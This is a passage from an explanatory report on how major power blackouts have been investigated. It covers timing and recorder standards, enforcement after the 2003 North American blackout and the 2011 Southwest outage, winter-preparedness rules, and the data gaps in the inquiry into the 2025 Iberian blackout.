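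Cummings's slides date the start of the split across Michigan to 16:10:36 and the separation of New York and New England to 16:10:48. If the line that triggered the scheme failed during that split, these events all happened within 12 seconds. With clocks a minute off, the records would have fitted either order. The order alone could rule out the first explanation, but to establish the second, investigators also had to show that the scheme had acted and what had triggered it.

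Investigators of a 2007 disturbance similarly reversed their first account of the order of events. Two large generators were connected to the grid by a single remaining line, and all three disconnected. Investigators first thought that losing the line had shut the generators down. They then compared the action of the line's relay with the opening of the circuit breakers on a common clock. The fault recording showed that the generators had fallen out of step with the grid before the relay disconnected the line.

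An accurate timestamp can still mislead if it refers to the wrong moment, as with the generators of 2003. In a 2015 disturbance around Washington, D.C., low voltage shut down a nuclear reactor, but the generator's breakers didn't open until about 52 seconds later. The relay that opened them was designed to wait until the generator had drawn power from the grid for a total of about 20 seconds, which took longer because the flow kept changing direction. Anyone who took the opening of the breakers as the time of failure would have placed it almost a minute late, and might have blamed the relay.

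### Rules for recorders

In February 2004 NERC told its regional councils to set criteria within a year for synchronised recorders at key power stations and substations. The Task Force went further in its Recommendation 28, calling on FERC and the Canadian authorities to require GPS-synchronised recorders at every category of facility whose data an investigation might need. It asked NERC and the grid companies to work out where high-speed recorders were missing and install them by the end of 2004. It also proposed letting companies recover the cost through their transmission rates.

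The Task Force specified that a device should time-stamp its data "at the point of observation". A record delayed by the control-room backlog would then still have the right time on it. The Task Force considered the cost of the clocks needed for this relatively modest. It also asked companies to keep data for a minimum period so that investigators could save what they needed.

NERC's standard on disturbance monitoring, PRC-002, turned these ideas into specific rules. The version FERC approved in 2015 requires clocks to be within two milliseconds of UTC, so investigators can order two events at different companies if their timestamps are more than four milliseconds apart. The standard requires fault recording and sequence of events recording mainly at substations where a short circuit would be most powerful, and dynamic recording at large generators and other important points.

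Owners must keep the data retrievable for ten days and supply it within 30 days of a request. Ten days would have been enough for the requests NERC sent three and eight days after the 2003 blackout. It would be too short if investigators discovered weeks later that they needed a recording from a distant company that no one had asked to preserve its data.

A separate standard, PRC-028, covers wind, solar and battery plants, which connect to the grid through inverters. Inverters can react within milliseconds, too fast for older monitoring to record. During the 2016 Blue Cut Fire in California, SCADA readings taken every four seconds showed a loss of 1,178 MW of solar power. Cummings reports that a later calculation from the grid's frequency put the momentary loss at 2,500 MW. More than half of that loss began and ended between readings, and even PMUs did not capture it.

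### Why phase angle needs microseconds

A PMU needs a far more accurate clock than a sequence of events recorder does because it measures phase angle. Voltage on an alternating-current grid rises and falls in a wave, and the phase angle is the position of that wave in its cycle, compared with a reference. The difference in angle between two places shows how stressed the grid is as it carries power between them, and it grows as lines fail and the remaining ones take on more load.

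This would have been a useful warning in 2003. Cummings shows that Cleveland's angle was normally about 25 degrees behind a reference point at Browns Ferry, a power station in Alabama. On 14 August the gap widened for about an hour. Analysis showed that disconnecting about 2,000 MW of demand before 16:10 could have stopped the cascade, but the control rooms had no live measurement of the angle.

The clock accuracy needed to measure the angle depends on the grid's frequency. At 60 hertz, a full cycle of 360 degrees takes 1/60 of a second, or 16,667 microseconds, so one degree takes about 46 microseconds. A clock that is wrong by two milliseconds shifts the measured angle by 43 degrees, far more than Cleveland's normal angle. That clock would still be accurate enough to record when a breaker opened.

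A 2005 technical standard allows PMUs a total error of 1%, which Robertson and Boston equate to about 0.57 degrees. If timing were the only source of error, the clock could be off by at most 26 microseconds. In practice, it has to be more accurate than that because the rest of the instrument also introduces error.

GPS made this feasible across a continent. Engineers had described synchronised phasor measurement in 1983, but the US government limited the precision of the public GPS signal until May 2000. Robertson and Boston say that President Clinton's order to end this practice made phasor measurement units (PMUs) much more useful. Messages from distant PMUs still take different times to reach a control centre, so a computer called a phasor data concentrator holds the early ones and groups all measurements by the time stamp each was given at the source.

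Storage was an obstacle at first. A typical PMU produces about 400 gigabytes of data a year, more than ten times what the entire 2003 inquiry collected. At 2004 prices of $20 to $30 a gigabyte, storing a year of data from one PMU cost $8,000 to $12,000. The Tennessee Valley Authority offered to host the data for the whole eastern grid, and by early 2006 it was receiving measurements from 30 PMUs. Federal grants helped increase the number in North America from a few hundred in 2009 to more than 1,700 by 2015, and the United States alone had well over 3,000 by 2023.

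Satellite timing can fail as well. NASPI's report on time synchronisation (2017) covers common equipment failures, satellite signal problems and cyber-security. An investigator still has to check a GPS timestamp against a neighbouring recorder, because a faulty satellite clock produces timestamps that look as precise as correct ones.

### From months to hours

The first large test came on 8 September 2011, when a cascade lasting about 11 minutes blacked out San Diego and cut off more than 7,800 MW of demand in the region. Investigators combined synchronised PMU and SCADA data. According to Robertson and Boston, the investigators had analysed the operational data within five hours and reconstructed the sequence of events within eight.

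The comparison with the three months spent on the 2003 blackout somewhat overstates the benefit of the new clocks. The 2011 blackout was much smaller, and Cummings counts the hours from when the analysis team received the data, which excludes the time spent collecting them. But nobody had to spend months on daisy chaining, and so much time was saved that the difference in size can't explain all of it.

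Better clocks would not have helped where recordings were missing. As San Diego became isolated, automatic devices disconnected 75% of its demand to bring it back into balance with supply, but generators shut down even faster. Investigators had too little data from the power stations to establish why. They suspected low voltage and falling frequency, which disconnecting customers was meant to correct.

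## Who was held responsible for blackouts, and were the remedies carried out?

Investigators held FirstEnergy chiefly responsible for starting the 2003 blackout. They also criticised its regional reliability council and the coordinators MISO and PJM. NERC fined none of them, because its rules were voluntary. The companies made most of the repairs asked of them within a year, and in 2005 Congress passed a law to make reliability rules binding. Several organisations paid millions of dollars under that law after a 2011 blackout in the Southwest. Non-binding advice had less effect. Power station owners in Texas largely ignored 2011 recommendations on preparing for winter, and millions of people lost power in a cold spell in 2021.

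### Four groups of causes, or three

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force tied each cause to the organisations whose duty was to prepare for what could go wrong. It sorted the causes of the Ohio phase into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and ECAR, the reliability council for its region, had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to a collapse of voltage.
- FirstEnergy's control room did not know that its own grid was deteriorating.
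- FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines.
- MISO and PJM had not given FirstEnergy effective help in diagnosing the problem.

The Task Force added the voltage group to its list of causes only after its interim report. Three months later, NERC published a list of causes without it. NERC called something a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and the causes together had to be enough to produce the blackout. FirstEnergy had been running the Cleveland–Akron area close to voltage collapse, but no such collapse started the cascade. NERC therefore put this weakness among 23 "other deficiencies", some of which could cause a blackout in different circumstances.

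The disagreement had little practical effect, since NERC ordered FirstEnergy to set new minimum voltages anyway. Both bodies also looked beyond equipment when assigning responsibility. NERC wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", because the people in charge of keeping trees clear of lines were responsible.

### How far back to look

Cummings sorts the events in a disturbance into four types. The initiating event starts the disturbance. The causal event, often called the root cause, may come much later and may need other conditions to cause damage. A contributory event makes the disturbance worse or creates the conditions for the causal event. A coincidental event happens at the same time but has no link that investigators can find. Cummings advises using the "coincidental" label with care because links can be hard to see.

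The 2003 blackout began when a power line sagged into a tree. The grid could survive the loss of that line, so investigators had to ask why the trees were there and why nobody reacted. Cummings tells investigators to look for "actionable" causes, which someone can change. He notes that one could call greed a root cause of the blackout, since someone wanted to save money on tree trimming, but nobody can correct greed. For the trees, the actionable causes included the lack of any clear rule on how far branches must be from a line.

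Regulators can, however, reduce the financial incentive to neglect maintenance. Fines make neglect more expensive, and the Task Force also recommended letting companies recover sensible tree-trimming costs through their electricity rates.

Investigators can also stop too early. Cummings distrusts the explanation that a protection system "performed as designed", because the design itself may be at fault. This was true of the relay on the Sammis–Star line, and NERC later had companies review the settings of similar relays across the grid.

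### Seven violations and no fines

NERC found seven violations of its rules. FirstEnergy alone committed four. It did not return its grid to a safe state within 30 minutes, warn its neighbours, use its analysis software to assess the grid, or give its control room adequate monitoring equipment. MISO committed two, by failing to alert other coordinators and by relying on out-of-date information in live operations. MISO and PJM shared the seventh, because they had no agreed procedure for a problem that one of them saw in the other's area. The rule on this was so vague that the Task Force could not say exactly what they had violated.

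None of the seven violations involved trees, because NERC had no specific rule on vegetation. An investigation that looked only for broken rules would have missed one of the best-established causes of the blackout.

Responsibility was also unclear because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO authority over its members' lines. The Task Force concluded that MISO should still have issued orders to FirstEnergy.

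NERC was poorly placed to enforce its rules. Its members voted on them, and its budget of $13 million a year came from industry dues. A company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. Regional councils did much of the checking and, for confidentiality reasons, did not tell NERC who had broken which rule. NERC concluded that its compliance programme had been only as good as the weakest council.

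Strict rules in one region also gave limited protection. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), which sets rules for the state's grid, found in its *Review of U.S.–Canada Power System Outage TF Report* (2007) that New York's grid company had followed every applicable rule, including state rules stricter than NERC's. The state still lost power because of a failure that began in Ohio. The compliance finding rests on the grid company's self-assessment, which NYSRC reviewed and accepted. But the outage shows why a well-run region would want binding rules for its neighbours.

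### Forty-six recommendations

The Task Force made 46 recommendations. Fourteen concerned institutions and law, 17 supported or extended measures that NERC had already ordered, 13 dealt with physical and computer security, and two were for Canada's nuclear regulator. Expert teams had written similar lists after every major North American blackout since 1965, yet several causes of the 2003 blackout closely resembled those of earlier blackouts. NERC had no effective process for checking whether anyone had carried out the earlier recommendations.

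The two governments therefore kept the Task Force going to monitor the results. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) divides many of the recommendations into components and names the bodies responsible for each. The table gives the report's count for three of the four groups.

| Recommendations | Components | Done | Awaiting regulators' approval | Not complete |
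|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14: institutions and law | 24 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| 15–31: NERC's technical and compliance measures | 58 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 45–46: Canadian nuclear regulator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three years after the blackout, 47 of the 82 components in the first two groups, or 57%, were complete. Regulators had not yet approved new standards needed for some of the security recommendations.

Specific repairs were made fastest. NERC had given FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM until 30 June 2004 to correct the direct causes. FirstEnergy replaced its control room software, improved its emergency training and filed a plan for cutting demand quickly around Cleveland and Akron. General Electric, which had made the faulty alarm software, said it had sent a warning and a fix to more than 100 other customers, which had played no part in the blackout but could have suffered the same failure.

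The Task Force defined "implemented" generously, counting a continuing task if the responsible body had made substantial progress and had a plan, and if some authority was overseeing the work. NERC supplied much of the evidence about its own progress. The Task Force had asked FirstEnergy to look for similar weaknesses in the other states where it operated, but closed the item after FirstEnergy replied that PJM was responsible for assessing those areas. It also dropped a demand that companies publish their tree-trimming plans online every year, after many companies objected that this would expose sensitive information.

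Voluntary follow-up was slower. In 2004 NERC audited 67 control areas and reliability coordinators to see whether they were ready for emergencies, and made 643 recommendations. The 2006 report could confirm action on 259 of them, about 40%.

### From advice to law

The Task Force considered a law from Congress the most important single step, and its first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005. Under the act, one certified organisation writes the standards and FERC approves them or sends them back. The organisation can fine companies that break an approved standard, subject to FERC's review. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day.

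FERC certified NERC for this role in July 2006. Until then NERC could only calculate the "hypothetical" penalty that a violation would have earned.

The first binding standards were imperfect. NYSRC noted FERC's concern in October 2006 that many of NERC's standards still had deficiencies named in the blackout report. FERC approved 83 standards in March 2007 but asked NERC to improve 56 of them. All 83 became enforceable that June. In Canada, NERC's standards were already mandatory in Ontario, New Brunswick and Alberta by 2006, while several other provinces were still preparing legislation.

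The system of mandatory reliability standards is still expanding. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC to write them for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

### The 2011 blackout in the Southwest

In 2009 FERC used its new powers to approve a $25 million settlement with Florida Power & Light over a 2008 blackout in Florida. The outage of 8 September 2011, which left about 2.7 million customers without power, was a harder test of those powers because it involved many companies in Arizona, southern California and Mexico.

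FERC and NERC staff published a joint report in April 2012, *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011*. A technician at Arizona Public Service had skipped a step while disconnecting equipment at a substation, which led to the loss of a 500 kV line. Power that had flowed west on that line moved to lower-voltage networks belonging to other companies and overloaded them in turn.

In Cummings's terms, the technician's mistake was the initiating event. The investigators looked mainly at why the grid could not survive the loss of a single line, which the rules required it to do. They found that companies had planned their operations without sufficiently considering their neighbours' networks or lower-voltage equipment. Control room operators also saw too little of what was happening outside their own areas. These problems closely resembled the failures of 2003 and had persisted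 for four years under mandatory standards. The report made 27 findings and recommendations.

The staff report explained the outage and left possible violations to a separate enforcement investigation. That investigation ended in five settlements with penalties.

| Organisation | Role in 2011 | Year of settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Owned the line that failed first | 2014 | $3.25 million |
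| Imperial Irrigation District | Ran one of the overloaded networks | 2014 | $12 million |
| Southern California Edison | Utility in southern California | 2014 | $0.65 million |
| California Independent System Operator | Ran most of California's grid | 2014 | $6 million |
| Western Electricity Coordinating Council | Reliability coordinator for the West | 2015 | $16 million |

The largest penalty went to the reliability coordinator, which was responsible for monitoring the whole region. The company whose technician had made the mistake paid about a fifth as much. The settlements let the organisations spend most of the $37.9 million in penalties on reliability improvements beyond those the standards required. The organisations neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules, so the settlements did not legally establish who was at fault.

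### Ten years of advice about winter

In early February 2011, a cold spell disabled power stations across Texas and the Southwest. FERC and NERC staff found that 210 generating units on the main Texas grid had failed, reduced output or not started. The grid company had to cut off 4,000 MW of demand. The investigators also found that Texas regulators had recommended better protection against cold after a similar event in December 1989, and that many plant owners had not followed that advice. Their August 2011 report recommended insulation, heating for exposed pipes and instruments, and regular checks before winter. NERC turned much of this into a voluntary guideline.

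The next severe test came in February 2021, when the Texas grid company cut off 20,000 MW at the worst point, five times as much as in 2011. More than 4.5 million people in the state lost power, and at least 210 died, according to a joint report by FERC, NERC and its regional bodies in November 2021. Across Texas and neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units failed or cut their output. Freezing equipment caused 44% of these outages and reductions, and fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, caused another 31%.

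Owners had done little to prepare. In 81% of the failures due to freezing, the temperature was above the minimum at which the owner had said the unit could run, so either the stated minimum was wrong or the owner had not maintained the protection it depended on.

Binding rules followed, requiring power station owners to have plans for cold weather from April 2023. Before the requirement took effect, a storm in December 2022 disabled about 90,500 MW of generation in the eastern United States, with frozen equipment again a leading cause. A stronger standard, EOP-012, took effect in October 2024. It sets a design temperature for each site, based on the coldest 0.2% of December to February hours since 2000, or roughly four hours in an average winter. An owner whose unit freezes must write a corrective action plan and carry it out. FERC approved a third version in September 2025 that narrowed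 the grounds for exemption.

The early results are encouraging. Grid companies avoided planned blackouts when bitter cold again hit much of the country in early 2026. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that FERC and NERC credited better preparation and transfers of power between regions. Storms differ in severity, so comparing them does not show how much the standards contributed. Patel (2026), in *Five Winters After Uri*, also writes that the system ran "very close to the edge". Walton (2026), in *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*, reports that in November NERC said most generators were ready for extreme cold, but its chief executive, Jim Robb, still saw "serious reliability risks" in winter.

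### Should one inquiry both explain and punish?

The 2003 inquiry looked for both causes and broken rules, as far as it could. One team worked out the causes, and a compliance team then used the results to look for violations. In 2011 FERC and NERC gave the two jobs to separate investigations, though both dealt with the same events and companies.

Supporters of separating investigation from enforcement argue that people who expect a fine or a lawsuit will tell investigators less. For this reason, international rules for air accidents make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and exclude the assignment of blame. Investigators looking for violations can also miss causes that no rule covers, such as the overgrown trees that touched power lines in the 2003 blackout.

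Aviation offers some evidence on whether protecting people from penalties makes them more candid. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1976. People do use the protection, but it is impossible to tell from the total how many would have reported without it.

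Control room staff who expect lawsuits or retaliation might hesitate to cut off customers, even to stop a cascade like the one in 2003. The Task Force asked governments to protect anyone who cut demand under approved guidelines. Some state regulators replied informally that existing protection was enough. The Task Force closed the item in 2006 but warned that retaliation could still be a powerful deterrent.

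The argument for punishing companies is that they left known problems unfixed when they faced no punishment. Companies' reports to NERC for 2004 and 2005 showed that trees were still touching power lines in many areas, even though such contact had contributed to the 2003 blackout. In Texas, power plant owners had two decades of warnings about cold weather before the 2011 blackouts and another ten years before those of 2021. However, the Task Force saw good effects from forms of pressure other than fines, including contracts in the West that required companies to follow reliability rules and increasing scrutiny by peers and the public in the Northeast.

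In 2003 power station owners faced no penalties from NERC, yet many told investigators little. Since 2007 companies have continued to report violations despite the risk of a fine. Most of NERC's cases come from the companies themselves, according to its annual enforcement reports, though these figures exclude any violations that companies have kept hidden. NERC encourages reporting by reducing penalties for companies that report a violation and cooperate.

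Penalties also depend on someone having explained an earlier failure and written a rule in response. In February 2021, no NERC standard required power stations to prepare for winter, so NERC could not fine the Texas owners for ignoring the 2011 advice to do so.

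## What could investigators of the 2025 Iberian blackout still not find out?

Investigators of the Iberian blackout never established why some of the first power plants disconnected, because the owners had no fault recordings to give them. They also could not put every event of the last seconds in order, and they had to estimate how much rooftop solar power was lost. Some Spanish records arrived late, after companies had cited confidentiality. The overall course of the blackout is still clear. The Spanish government, the grid company Red Eléctrica and the generating companies all describe a failure to control the voltage, and they disagree mainly about whose job it was to control it.

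### A cascade of rising voltage

The blackout came on a typical spring day, when Spain was exporting up to 5,000 MW. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises the first findings of the European inquiry, describes two periods in which power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower and extended across the continent. Control room staff reduced the swings by cutting exports to France, connecting extra lines in southern Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. These steps also raised the voltage.

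The voltage of an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus, so reducing exports and connecting more lines both tend to raise the voltage.

Power stations can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. NESO, which runs Britain's grid, explains that thermal plants in Spain had to regulate voltage as it changed, whereas wind and solar farms kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power when generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 units if it cut its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high.

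Plants also have relays that disconnect them when the voltage could damage their equipment. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises at its neighbours, and their relays may then disconnect them too. The table lists the losses up to 12:33:18. Klaus Kaschnitz, who helped lead the inquiry, called that moment the "point of no return", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

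| Time (CEST) | Loss | Cause, as far as investigators knew in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 208 MW of scattered wind and solar power, and a rise of about 317 MW in the net demand of local networks | Unknown |
| Just after 12:32:57 | 355 MW through one transformer in Granada | Overvoltage relay on the transformer's 220 kV side |
| 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820 | About 725 MW of solar power at two substations in Badajoz | Unknown |
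| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18.020 | About 930 MW of wind and solar power in five provinces | Overvoltage relays in some cases, unknown in most |

The Iberian grid began to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid at 12:33:19. Its lines to Morocco and France disconnected over the next few seconds, and the direct-current link to France followed at 12:33:23.960.

As the frequency fell, automatic schemes disconnected customers to bring demand back into balance with supply. This also reduced the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, warns that such schemes can speed up a collapse when the grid's voltage is already too high. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest generating companies, paid for the review. The Portugal News (2026) reports that Portugal's grid was fully restored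 after 12 hours and Spain's after 16.

### One or two readings of the collapse

The first loss of generation in Badajoz came 7.5 seconds before the direct-current link stopped carrying power. A control room system that reads each instrument every four seconds gets one or two readings in that time. These readings can show that the voltage was high and then gone, but not which plant's disconnection pushed which neighbouring plant over its voltage limit.

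Faster instruments also left some doubt about whether the voltage was above Spain's upper limit of 435 kV when the first line in Badajoz disconnected. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) recorded 435.4 kV on the 400 kV grid at that moment, just over the limit. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) lists the last control room readings there, which ranged from 429.9 to 434.0 kV and were all within the limit.

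Neither figure is conclusive. The control room readings could have been seconds old. A PMU calculates each value from a short stretch of the voltage wave and usually stamps it with the time at the middle of that stretch, so a value stamped at the moment of a disconnection can partly reflect the voltage afterward. The investigators cautioned that the loss of generation might already have affected the 435.4 kV figure. In that case, the high voltage could be partly a result of the disconnection rather than its cause.

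### A panel required by law

European law already required an inquiry in 2025, whereas in 2003 two heads of government had to create one from scratch. Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 sets rules for running transmission grids, and a method adopted under it, the Incident Classification Scale, ranks incidents by severity. A blackout is scale 3, the highest. An expert panel has to collect data on any scale 3 incident, find the root causes and publish recommendations. ENTSO-E set up the panel on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the blackout, and it met 16 times.

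The panel had 45 members when it published its factual findings and 49 by the end. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts 30 from European and national regulators and 19 from grid companies and regional coordination centres, which help neighbouring grid companies plan together. Kaschnitz, of the Austrian grid company APG, and Richárd Balog, of the Hungarian grid company MAVIR, led the panel. The blackout had not directly affected either company. The Spanish, Portuguese and French grid companies each supplied an expert, and three members came from CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator. Generating companies and the distributors that run local networks had no seats.

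One of EPRI's general principles counts against this arrangement. EPRI argues that grid companies involved in a blackout, their associations and the regulators that approve their rules typically cannot be the main or only investigators, because they have interests to defend. EPRI does not present this as a verdict on the panel, and its own sponsors also had a stake in the outcome. Outside chairs and members from a dozen countries gave the panel some protection against bias towards Red Eléctrica, but the companies that owned much of the missing evidence had no representatives on it.

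The panel worked in two phases. Its 262-page factual report of 3 October 2025 left out causes and recommendations, much as the first public timeline had in 2003. The 472-page final report followed on 20 March 2026.

The classification scale counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds, which was too long for part of this event. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in a blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The swings before the blackout did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. If the grid had recovered after 16 seconds, the scale would have recorded lost generators but no voltage violation in Spain.

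### The letter to Madrid

The panel received the data it was entitled to from the affected TSOs. But much of what it needed belonged to distributors and generating companies, which it contacted through Red Eléctrica. ENTSO-E first sent Red Eléctrica a reminder of the law to help the company obtain this data. Red Eléctrica replied that these firms were reluctant to share it because they said the law bound them to confidentiality.

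On 28 May 2025 ENTSO-E's president and the chair of its board therefore wrote to Sara Aagesen, the Spanish minister responsible for energy. In their letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), they asked for all the data listed in three annexes of the classification method: the common data for any incident, the data specific to this kind of incident, and the additional data for investigating incidents of the two most serious grades. They also asked for any other data from third parties that the panel considered necessary. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential and to use it only for this investigation.

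In its letter, ENTSO-E suggested three ways to get the data. Red Eléctrica could pass it on, the ministry could supply it from the government's own inquiry, or the owners could send it directly with the ministry's support. All three depended on someone in Spain agreeing to help. ENTSO-E copied in the European energy commissioner and the head of ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, but did not threaten a penalty.

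The Spanish government already had some of the material. Its own report, published within three weeks of the letter, included data from all relevant parties in Spain, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel will review the reports on the 28th April blackout* (2025). Yet in August the panel was still waiting for some Spanish data. In an update on the panel's 18 August meeting, ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) says the panel could not keep to its original, more ambitious schedule because of "significant difficulties" with several distributors and generating companies. The panel published its factual findings before the legal deadline, but some Spanish information was still missing.

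Portugal and France delivered their data on time. ECO News names 19 generating companies whose data went into the Portuguese contribution, including Spain's Iberdrola. The comparison is a little unfair to Spain, because no generator in Portugal or France disconnected before 12:33:18, so their owners had much less to explain. Spanish owners also had a reason for caution beyond confidentiality, because some of the panel's members worked for CNMC, which could bring cases against the owners and later did.

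### Trips that stayed unexplained

In October 2025 the panel could give a cause for the 355 MW lost in Granada and for some of the 930 MW lost in the last group, but not for the 208 MW of scattered generation or the 725 MW lost in Badajoz. By March 2026 it described all three large losses as disconnections due to overvoltage. But the final report, in a passage quoted by WattClarity, still left the cause of some earlier trips open for lack of fault recordings. Every owner concerned said it had no such data.

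"Overvoltage" only partly explains why a plant disconnected. A relay's settings show the voltage at which it should act and how long it should wait. Without a fault recording, investigators cannot tell whether the relay followed those settings, misread the voltage or acted for another reason, such as a fault inside the plant. The panel found that many protection settings broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Plants in the group therefore likely disconnected too early, but this finding does not prove that any particular plant did.

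Even with more legal power, investigators could not have obtained recordings that did not exist. A recording can be missing because the plant had no recorder, because the recorder did not start, or because newer data overwrote the old. Requesting data quickly can prevent the last of these. The panel first met 14 days after the blackout, while NERC's standard in North America requires owners to keep such data for 10 days. The Spanish government's own committee acted sooner, agreeing on 30 April to form working groups on the power system and on cyber-security.

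### Close events, distant swings and small solar panels

The final report also warns that its sequence of events may be incomplete. Many events happened almost together, and not all the data had time stamps accurate enough to show which came first. The two losses in Badajoz were 0.36 seconds apart, so two clocks that could each be wrong by 0.2 seconds could not reliably show their order. Knowing the order would help show whether the first loss had caused the second.

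Investigators had to estimate how much power was lost in parts of the network that the TSO could not fully observe. One way was to use the fall in frequency, which is larger when a grid loses more power. For the group of losses after 12:33:17, companies' data added up to about 930 MW, but the estimate from frequency was more than 1,100 MW. This left at least 170 MW with no identified source. Some of it may have been generation that no one reported, and some may be error in the estimate.

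According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the grid had too few phasor measurement units (PMUs) for the panel to fully reconstruct the earlier swings. In Red Eléctrica's reading of the final report, a power plant in Badajoz drove the first swing, which possibly provoked the second.

Iberdrola gave EPRI PMU data from 74 points on the Spanish grid, covering 11:00 to the collapse. EPRI calculated that the swings had almost no damping, meaning they would hardly have died away by themselves, and took this as a sign that the control room's measures were relatively ineffective. The panel judged the same measures successful because the swings stopped. EPRI's damping figure can't show whether a weak grid or a faulty plant caused the swings, because a swing also appears undamped while a plant is driving it.

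Rooftop solar was the part of the system that investigators could see least clearly. In the minute before the Granada loss, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW. The rise may have come from small solar units (under 1 MW) disconnecting, people using more electricity, or both. ENTSO-E's slides on the final report show disconnections of small units, but the data comes from a single inverter company. Inverters convert the output of solar panels for the grid, and their makers can sometimes see how units behave when the grid company cannot. One maker's data covers only a sample of the small units, though, and those units may have had different settings from the rest.

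This gap affects the explanation of the blackout because Red Eléctrica lists the loss of small solar units among the main causes. When rooftop panels disconnect, the homes below them draw more power from the transmission grid. The expert panel argued that this reduced the load on some transmission lines and so raised their voltage. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is an estimate.

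### Who should have held the voltage down?

The panel concluded that there was no single root cause. It lists factors including wind and solar farms that did not respond to voltage, conventional plants that responded poorly, and shunt reactors that staff had to switch by hand. Shunt reactors are devices that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

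The other accounts start from much the same facts but emphasise different causes. The government's committee criticised both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power plants. According to a summary by Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, the committee concluded that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few synchronous units (the large spinning generators that can regulate voltage) and that several conventional plants had not responded correctly. Some plants had also disconnected before the voltage passed the legal threshold.

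Red Eléctrica denies any failure of its own. It based its first report, of 18 June, on its own "black box" and the data others had sent by then (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It said it had scheduled generation assuming that every plant would meet its obligations. After the panel's final report, the company argued that the grid was designed to survive the loss of any one element, but there had been at least nine incorrect disconnections. It also pointed to simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if conventional plants absorbed more reactive power.

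The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, who heads their association Aelec, said in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, despite many earlier warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). EPRI likewise found that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. It also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which it thought could have made the situation harder for staff to follow.

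Differences in data explain only a small part of this dispute. Red Eléctrica's *El Expert Panel europeo confirma la secuencia de hechos* (2025) states that the panel's sequence of events matches its own. The number of synchronous units running can also be established without any missing recording. A unit in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then decided in the morning that the grid could do without a replacement for the rest of the day. The parties disagree about whether that decision was reasonable.

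The rules also left room for disagreement. A voltage of 430 kV is within Spain's limit of 435 kV but above Portugal's limit of 420 kV. Red Eléctrica can therefore describe the morning's voltages as within limits while EPRI describes some of the same readings as in the "emergency operating range". Conventional plants had to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, so a plant that missed that level at 12:32 had not necessarily broken the rule. The rule did not specify how quickly plants had to respond, and there was no penalty for missing the target.

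Investigators need local data to check the charge that plants disconnected incorrectly. Red Eléctrica measures voltage on the transmission grid, but many wind and solar farms connect through other companies' substations at 220 kV. In Granada, the grid side of a transformer was at 417.9 kV, well within the limit, when the relay on the other side detected an overvoltage. Whether the relay was right depends on its settings and on the voltage at 220 kV, which investigators cannot determine from a reading on the 400 kV side. If a plant has no fault recordings, they may never be able to check whether it disconnected correctly.

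Some of the evidence is also private. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas university in Madrid, used unpublished data from Endesa and Iberdrola in a study they wrote for the two companies. Such data can be accurate but incomplete, because the companies chose what to supply and outsiders cannot check whether anything is missing. A shared data store like the one in Princeton in 2003 would have let each side test the other's technical claims, though it would not have ended the argument over scheduling.

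### Recommendations and first penalties

The final report makes 22 recommendations, according to ECO News. Several address the gaps in the evidence. The panel asked for better monitoring and closer exchange of data among grid companies, distributors and generators. Digital Substation reports that the panel also wanted more phasor measurement units, automatic detection of swings and a standard way for transmission system operators and distributors to share data after an incident. Kaschnitz proposed a deeper study of small generating units with distributors and manufacturers, because together these units can account for a large loss of power.

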